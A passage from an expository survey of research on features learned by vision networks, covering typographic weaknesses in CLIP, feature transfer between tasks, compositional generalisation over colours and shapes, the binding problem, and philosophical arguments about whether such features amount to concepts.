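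Later work suggests that reading and object recognition use separate routes. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) describes research that traced the attacks to particular attention heads in CLIP's later layers, which pass information about the text to the class token. Each attention head combines information across image patches in its own way. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports that earlier research showed CLIP's visual and written information can be separated. A multimodal unit may therefore be a place where two routes meet, rather than a single detector that handles pictures and words the same way.

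The weakness extends beyond the original CLIP. *Dyslexify* (2025) attributes it to training on captions, which is common in vision-language models. *Not What You Asked For* cites a test of 99 such models, in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26 per cent on average.

Not every subject has its own unit. CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco unit and no clear combination of "California" and "city" units that represents it. OpenAI suspects that the information is in a direction or a more complicated pattern. Shared features can also carry harmful associations. For example, OpenAI found a unit for the Middle East that was associated with terrorism.

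### Moving features to a new task

The usual way to test transfer is to copy some layers of a trained network into a new one, freeze them, and train the remaining layers on a different task. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues did this with an eight-layer network in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014). They divided ImageNet's classes at random into two groups of 500 and trained one network on each group. They then copied between one and seven layers from one of these networks, starting with the layer nearest the input, into new networks and trained the remaining layers on the other group.

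A network can score lower after copying even if the copied features suit the new classes, because neighbouring layers adapt to each other during training and newly trained layers may not recover that fit. As a control, Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from a network, froze them, and retrained the rest on the *same* classes. If the original network got 62 per cent right, the control 58, and the transfer network, whose copied layers were trained on other classes, 56, then four percentage points of the loss would come from breaking the fit between layers and two from features specific to those other classes.

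The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell in layers 3 to 5 mainly because copying broke the fit between layers, and in layers 6 and 7 mainly because the features were specialised for the original classes. By the last copied layer, accuracy had fallen by 8 per cent.

The random split made transfer fairly easy, because each half of ImageNet contained several kinds of cat and many dogs. In a harder version, one group had 551 classes of mostly man-made things and the other had 449 natural ones. Accuracy fell by 25 per cent at the last copied layer. This drop would be expected if late layers contain features for parts such as wheels or snouts, which are useful within one group but not in the other. Even so, transferred features were far better than random ones, which left the network close to chance from the third layer on.

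The experiment shows that features learned for some classes are useful for others. Each new network trained on about 645,000 photographs, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can learn the other classes from little data. The researchers also copied whole layers, so the results don't identify which features in a layer were useful.

Zhou and colleagues followed single units as they retrained networks. Slightly more than half of the units kept their label, both when a network trained on ImageNet was retrained on scenes and when one trained on scenes was retrained on ImageNet. The researchers sorted the 117 units whose labels changed in the retraining from ImageNet to scenes by what the old and new labels had in common.

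| What the two labels share | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| Nothing clear | 8 |

Two dog units became units for horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures. But for 96 of the 117 units, the old and new concepts shared only a shape, texture or colour, so these units may have carried over just a simple visual pattern. Some units changed in steps, such as the one that went from white dogs to "white", then "crystalline", then waterfalls.

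Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, studied a model that did learn from few examples. Its training method leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra inputs for each new task. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare which entries were most active for each class before and after this training.

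Training raised accuracy on a collection of flower images from 56.3 to 88.1 per cent, but mostly the same entries remained active. On average, 10.8 entries per class were highly active both before and after training, and only 0.01 became highly active. Lim and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned new connections between existing features and the new classes. Accuracy on flower classes left out of the training fell slightly, from 69.3 to 68.4 per cent, which fits this explanation. The main exception was a collection of satellite images, where an average of 4.1 entries per class became highly active and 6.9 remained so.

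This is the most direct evidence that existing features can support new classes with little data. But the method couldn't change CLIP's weights, which limited how far the model's features could change. Lim and colleagues also trained the autoencoder on the original CLIP, so it might have missed a feature that appeared only after adaptation, though they checked that it still worked on the adapted model.

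The largest vision models can now be used for many tasks without changing their weights, which are then called frozen. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights in *DINOv3*. A simple classifier using its frozen features identified plant and animal species in the iNaturalist 2021 collection with 89.8 per cent accuracy, the highest of the models they compared. With larger trained components added, the same features gave state-of-the-art results in detecting and outlining objects.

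These results show that the features are broadly useful, but they relied on large labelled collections. The object detector had 100 million weights of its own and learned from more than 118,000 photographs. A video test came closer to learning from little data. Siméoni and colleagues started with an object's outline in the first frame and found the object in later frames by matching patches, without further training. DINOv3 scored 83.3 out of 100 on one collection of videos, but following one dog through a video is easier than recognising dogs in general.

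### Can features transfer without any concept of a part?

A network that recognises a new flower might be using a petal feature it learned from other flowers, and might also be using general features for colours, edges and textures. In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) tested how much a network can recognise with such general features. They trained a vision transformer only on abstract shapes and textures generated by computer programs, so its training included no photographs of petals, beaks or wheels.

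Each photograph received the most common label among the photographs in a stored, labelled collection whose features most closely matched its own. The network received no further training. The table shows the percentage accuracy of networks trained on different images.

| Training images | Flowers | Birds | Food | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.4 | 55.2 | 64.5 | 68.9 |
| Places (scenes) | 59.5 | 19.1 | 47.8 | 47.3 |
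| Abstract images | 75.2 | 27.1 | 48.7 | 37.9 |
| None (random weights) | 11.2 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 1.8 |

The network trained on abstract images did better on flowers and birds than the one trained on millions of real scenes. Features can therefore transfer well without being learned from parts of real objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the scene network used some of its capacity for distinctions that don't help with flowers or birds.

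However, general features didn't explain all of the accuracy on ImageNet's own classes, where the abstract network scored 9 points below the scene network and 31 below the ImageNet network. Some of its mistakes suggest why. Networks trained on photographs gave similar features to the hub and spokes of a bicycle wheel, while the abstract network gave them different ones. In a photograph of a balance, it also separated the dial's face from its hand, and it matched the photograph to one with similar-looking regions but a different kind of object.

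So photographs seem to teach a network which differently textured pieces belong to the same object. This differs slightly from learning a wheel feature that can be used for any vehicle. To test for one, researchers could teach a frozen network to recognise rickshaws from a few photographs, then switch off its wheel feature. If the network became worse at recognising rickshaws with visible wheels, but not those with hidden wheels, it would have learned the new class partly by using its existing wheel feature.

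## Can networks combine known features in new ways?

Someone who knows what stripes and chairs look like can recognise a striped chair the first time they see one. A network might fail to, even if it has a feature for stripes that it uses to recognise zebras, tigers and shirts. If it learned about chairs from photographs of plain ones, its chair feature may partly depend on plain surfaces and so respond more weakly to a striped chair. A network can therefore share a feature among several classes it already knows without being able to combine features freely, which requires each feature to keep working alongside things it never appeared with in training.

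Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. It is harder than the transfer to new classes described in the previous section, because the network gets no examples of the new combination.

### Withholding combinations

To test whether a network can combine known features in new ways, researchers train it to name two properties of an image, such as colour and shape. They leave some combinations out of the training images and later measure accuracy on those combinations. Every colour and every shape still has to appear somewhere in training, because otherwise the network would have to name a colour or shape it had never seen.

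A small version has three colours and three shapes:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | train | train | withhold |
| Blue | withhold | train | train |
| Green | train | withhold | train |

Suppose a network gives each shape 1 point if it matches the outline in the image and 2 points if it appeared with the image's colour in training. A red square then scores 3 for "square", 2 for "circle" and 0 for "triangle", so the network gets the shape right, as it does for all six training combinations. But a red triangle scores 1 for "triangle" and 2 for each of the other shapes, so the network gets it wrong, along with the other two withheld combinations. If the outline were worth 2 points and the colour 1, the network would get all nine combinations right. Both versions are perfect on the training combinations, so only tests on the withheld ones can distinguish them.

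With fewer training combinations, the network needs the outline even less. If it were trained only on red squares, blue circles and green triangles, it could identify every shape from its colour alone.

### Cars from unseen angles

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, ran this test with more realistic images. One of their datasets shows five car models from five ranges of viewing angle in computer-generated street scenes. They withheld five of the 25 combinations, so that each model and each range was missing once, and trained networks on different numbers of the remaining 20. Every training set had 3,400 images, so a network trained on ten combinations saw about 340 images of each, and one trained on 20 saw about 170.

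Training on more combinations substantially raised accuracy on the withheld ones, although it slightly lowered accuracy on new images of the trained ones. The same happened with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. Accuracy still rose when Madan and colleagues started with the angles closest to the withheld ones and then added more distant ones, so the gain was not just due to larger sets being more likely to include close angles.

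Madan and colleagues also compared a single network that named both the car and the angle with two separate networks that each named one. The single network did as well or slightly better on trained combinations, but the pair did much better on combinations withheld from training. This held even when the pair had only an eighth as many units. They suggest that shared layers have to keep information about both properties, while a network that names only cars can learn to ignore the angle.

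To see whether single units reflected this, they scored each unit in the last convolutional layer. For a unit that prefers one car model, the score combines the selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues used with a measure of how little the unit's response depends on the angle:

score = √(selectivity × invariance),

where invariance is 1 minus the difference between the unit's highest and lowest average activation for its preferred car across the angles.

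Suppose a unit has activations of 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 for a Ford Thunderbird from the five angles and averages 0.1 for other cars. Its selectivity is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, its invariance is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and its score is 0.8. Another unit has an activation of 1 for a Thunderbird from the front and 0 for everything else. Its selectivity is 1 because it never fires for other cars. But it doesn't help the network recognise a Thunderbird from the side, and its invariance and score are both 0.

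The median score rose with the number of training combinations and was higher in the separate networks. Accuracy on withheld combinations followed much the same pattern. Madan and colleagues conclude that these specialised units help networks generalise. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation. More varied training could have raised both the scores and the accuracy without one causing the other. The result helps explain why selectivity alone is a poor guide to a unit's usefulness.

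### Variety and quantity

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, asked whether more training images would solve the problem. They trained ResNet-50s to name two properties, each with n possible values. Each value appeared in k combinations during training. The grid of shapes and colours above has n = 3 and k = 2.

In that setting, the networks were almost perfect on trained combinations, but their accuracy at naming coloured digits fell by about 78 per cent on combinations withheld from training. In every image collection, accuracy on at least one property fell much less, by 3 to 17 per cent. This would make sense if the networks used the more easily recognised property as a clue to the other.

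Drops of 60 to 80 per cent remained even with four times as many images. However, Uselis and colleagues ran this part of the study with k = 1, so each colour appeared with only one shape. A network can't learn from more images of red squares whether to go by colour or shape. The result shows that more images can't make up for a complete lack of variety, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do for data with some variety.

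Accuracy on withheld combinations rose when each property had more values and when each value appeared in more combinations. In most collections, it passed 90 per cent once training covered more than about three quarters of the grid. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test images to choose the best version of each network, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes.

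Large collections of web images may not provide this variety. Uselis and colleagues checked which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, and found that most possible pairs never did. Rare or missing pairs include "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

### Representations that add up

Training on more combinations also changed how the networks represented the images. When training covered less than a tenth of the combinations, even a probe trained on the full grid couldn't reliably read the two properties from the network's activity. When it covered about a quarter, the probe could read both, but the network still made many mistakes on withheld combinations. The representation became close to additive only when training covered most of the grid, meaning that the network's activity for an image was roughly the sum of one part for its colour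 and another for its shape.

An additive representation lets a network handle combinations it has never seen. Suppose two units in a trained network have these activations:

- red square: 3 and 1
- red circle: 3 and 4
- blue circle: 1 and 4

In this example, a red circle gives activations of 3 and 4. Changing red to blue lowers the first activation by 2, and changing the circle to a square lowers the second by 3. If the representation is additive, a blue square gives 1 and 1, even though the network never saw one in training. A classifier that has learned to tell squares from circles by the second activation will therefore classify the blue square correctly.

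Uselis and colleagues proved that if a representation is perfectly additive, two combinations per value can be enough to classify all the others. With ten colours and ten shapes, a network could learn from 20 combinations and generalise to the other 80. The proof also assumes that the parts of the representation for different values are sufficiently independent, which is harder to satisfy with more values.

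In this example, one unit tracks colour and the other shape, but additivity doesn't require that. After a rotation like the one Bau and colleagues used, the activity would still be the sum of a colour part and a shape part. So a network can combine features without a unit for each, as long as it has a suitable direction for each.

A follow-up study, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), proved that, under certain conditions, a network can't generalise fully without an additive representation. The directions for different properties must also be at right angles, so that a change in colour doesn't affect the reading for shape. The proof covers properties with two values and classifiers that compute weighted sums. It also requires classifiers trained on different sets of combinations to agree exactly,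 which real ones rarely do.

Existing networks meet these conditions only partly. In models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, additive parts explained about 40 to 60 per cent of the relevant variation in activity, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Models with more additive representations also did better on combinations withheld from the final classifier. But the models themselves may have seen some of these combinations in their own training, so these results are weaker evidence of recombination than those from networks trained from scratch.

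Work on image generators also suggests that variety in the training data matters. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), the number of combinations in training mattered more than the number of images. Models trained on 75 per cent of a grid of colours and shapes drew every withheld combination correctly. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell as more combinations were withheld, especially for spatial relations, and that smaller training sets worsened the drop. These results may be compatible, since a colour and a shape can belong to one object but a spatial relation always involves at least two.

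### A red cube and a blue sphere

With two objects, an additive representation runs into a new difficulty. If a network represents a scene by adding up its colours and shapes, then

red + cube + blue + sphere = blue + cube + red + sphere,

so it can't distinguish a red cube and a blue sphere from a blue cube and a red sphere. The difficulty of keeping track of which features belong together is called the binding problem. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, describes exactly this error. Shown a red cube and a blue sphere, a model may accept the caption "a blue cube and a red sphere".

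A network can tell a red cube and blue sphere from a blue cube and red sphere if it multiplies each object's colour by its shape before adding. Let red be 1 and blue −1, and let cube be 1 and sphere −1. Adding all four values gives 0 for both scenes. Adding the products instead gives 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 for the first scene and (−1) × 1 + 1 × (−1) = −2 for the second.

CLIP seems to represent which colour goes with which shape, but it doesn't use this information when it compares an image with a caption. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found that CLIP's representation of a two-object scene is roughly the sum of one part for each object. When they subtracted the part for one object and added the part for another, the result behaved like the representation of a scene with that object replaced. Probes could identify the objects from the image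 representation with 96 per cent accuracy.

They suspect that CLIP has no general rule for combining, say, "red" and "cube", and learns each object as a special case. Nothing would then make its image and text networks produce matching representations of an object neither has seen. To test this, they trained small networks to predict CLIP's representation from a list of the colours and shapes in a scene. For scenes made of objects left out of this training, the predictions usually contained the right colours and shapes, but the predicted image representations identified the right objects less than 20 per cent of the time. This shows that CLIP's way of combining properties is hard to learn from examples. It is reasonable to infer that this way of combining properties causes CLIP's errors with captions, but the experiment doesn't test that directly.

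This type of model can avoid the problem. Uselis and colleagues trained new pairs of networks to match scenes with descriptions, as CLIP does, and tested them on scenes made entirely of unseen objects. With 400 possible objects, the networks became accurate only when training included about half of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30 per cent was enough. In the largest test, with 125,000 possible objects, raising the share from 30 to 40 per cent took accuracy from below chance to almost perfect. The networks that generalised best were also those whose representations fitted a simple formula based on multiplying properties. Most of these networks received scenes as lists of symbols, not images, but the researchers report similar results for networks trained on pixels.

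Binding is also hard to measure. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) notes that studies in which CLIP appears not to represent how features are paired rely mainly on linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums. Such a probe could miss information that can be recovered only by multiplying two activations.

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found another way of binding features in models that pass an image to a language model to answer questions about it. These models use an object's position as a kind of tag. If "red" and "cube" both carry the tag for the left of the image, the model treats them as belonging to the same object, and the same tag works for any other colour and shape. The researchers traced the models' binding errors to failures of this mechanism.

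People seem to avoid such errors, which psychologists call illusory conjunctions, by attending to one object at a time. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) suggests that models are prone to them because they process all patches of an image at once. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026) studied models that "point" to each object in turn by giving its coordinates. Training models to do this on new tasks eliminated binding errors and let them generalise to new combinations. This result is encouraging, but it depends on the model going through the image step by step, so it doesn't show that the vision network alone can keep the objects' features apart.

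### Are these features concepts?

Whether features that combine in these ways count as concepts depends partly on what a concept is for. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, use the example of an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle. After seeing one, a person can recognise others, sketch new versions, point out the parts and invent a related vehicle. The person can do this by treating it as two wheels joined by a platform, with a post that holds handlebars. The argument runs roughly as follows:

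1. Someone who has a concept can use it in new ways, including some they never practised.
2. To do this, they need to represent parts and the relations between them explicitly.
3. Networks trained to recognise objects learn features for parts, but they don't represent relations explicitly.
4. These networks therefore lack much of what people have when they have a concept.

Lake and colleagues grant that such networks have "at least a limited notion of compositionality", because a new object can activate a new combination of part detectors.

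Some evidence that explicit parts and relations matter comes from a program that represents each handwritten character as pen strokes and the relations between them. After practising on five alphabets, it learned new characters from a single example about as well as people, who made errors 4 per cent of the time. The best convolutional networks made errors 23 per cent of the time after the same practice. Explicit parts and relations are therefore one way to learn quickly, though there may be others.

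In Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic*, the starting point is a puzzle from the philosopher John Locke, who held that general ideas come from experience. Every triangle we see has particular angles and sides, so how do we form an idea of triangles in general? Locke wrote that such an idea must be "all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley ridiculed him for it. Buckner thinks convolutional networks show how Locke could have been right:

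1. To form a general category from particular examples, a mind has to treat the examples as similar despite irrelevant differences, such as size, position and angle.
2. Convolutional networks do this. Their filters detect different versions of a feature, pooling keeps the strongest response, and many layers repeat the process.
3. They learn this from examples, using general methods and no built-in knowledge of the category.
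4. They therefore form abstractions of the kind Locke needed.

Buckner doesn't argue that networks have concepts in the stricter sense associated with the philosopher Gottlob Frege, which requires shared meanings and objective standards of correctness. His claim also doesn't require each category to have its own unit, so he could accept Freiesleben's doubts about single units.

The experiments by Madan and colleagues are the most direct evidence on Buckner's claim that networks learn to ignore irrelevant differences. They found units that respond to one car from any angle, as Buckner would expect. In their test with digits in different positions, removing the final pooling step reduced accuracy on unseen combinations to the baseline. But the networks became good at ignoring viewpoint only when training included enough combinations, so the design alone doesn't guarantee abstraction. Networks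 also rely on local cues, so what remains after they discard irrelevant differences may be a patch of texture or a piece of outline instead of anything common to all chairs.

The DINO models learned without labels, yet their representations are also partly additive. This partly answers another possible objection, that networks trained on labels get part of the abstraction from people, who have already decided which photographs count as chairs.

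Lake and colleagues' crucial claim is that networks lack explicit relations. The experiments with colours and shapes show that networks can combine properties in new ways, but a colour and a shape aren't parts, and naming both doesn't require a relation between objects. The binding experiments come closer to testing that claim. CLIP's errors with captions support Lake and colleagues' view of ordinary image networks, but the position tags that Assouel and colleagues found work much like the explicit representation of objects that Lake and colleagues asked for. It is less clear whether a network could use such tags to understand an unfamiliar vehicle. It would have to represent that the post stands on the platform and holds the handlebars, and the image generators had the most trouble with new combinations that involved spatial relations.
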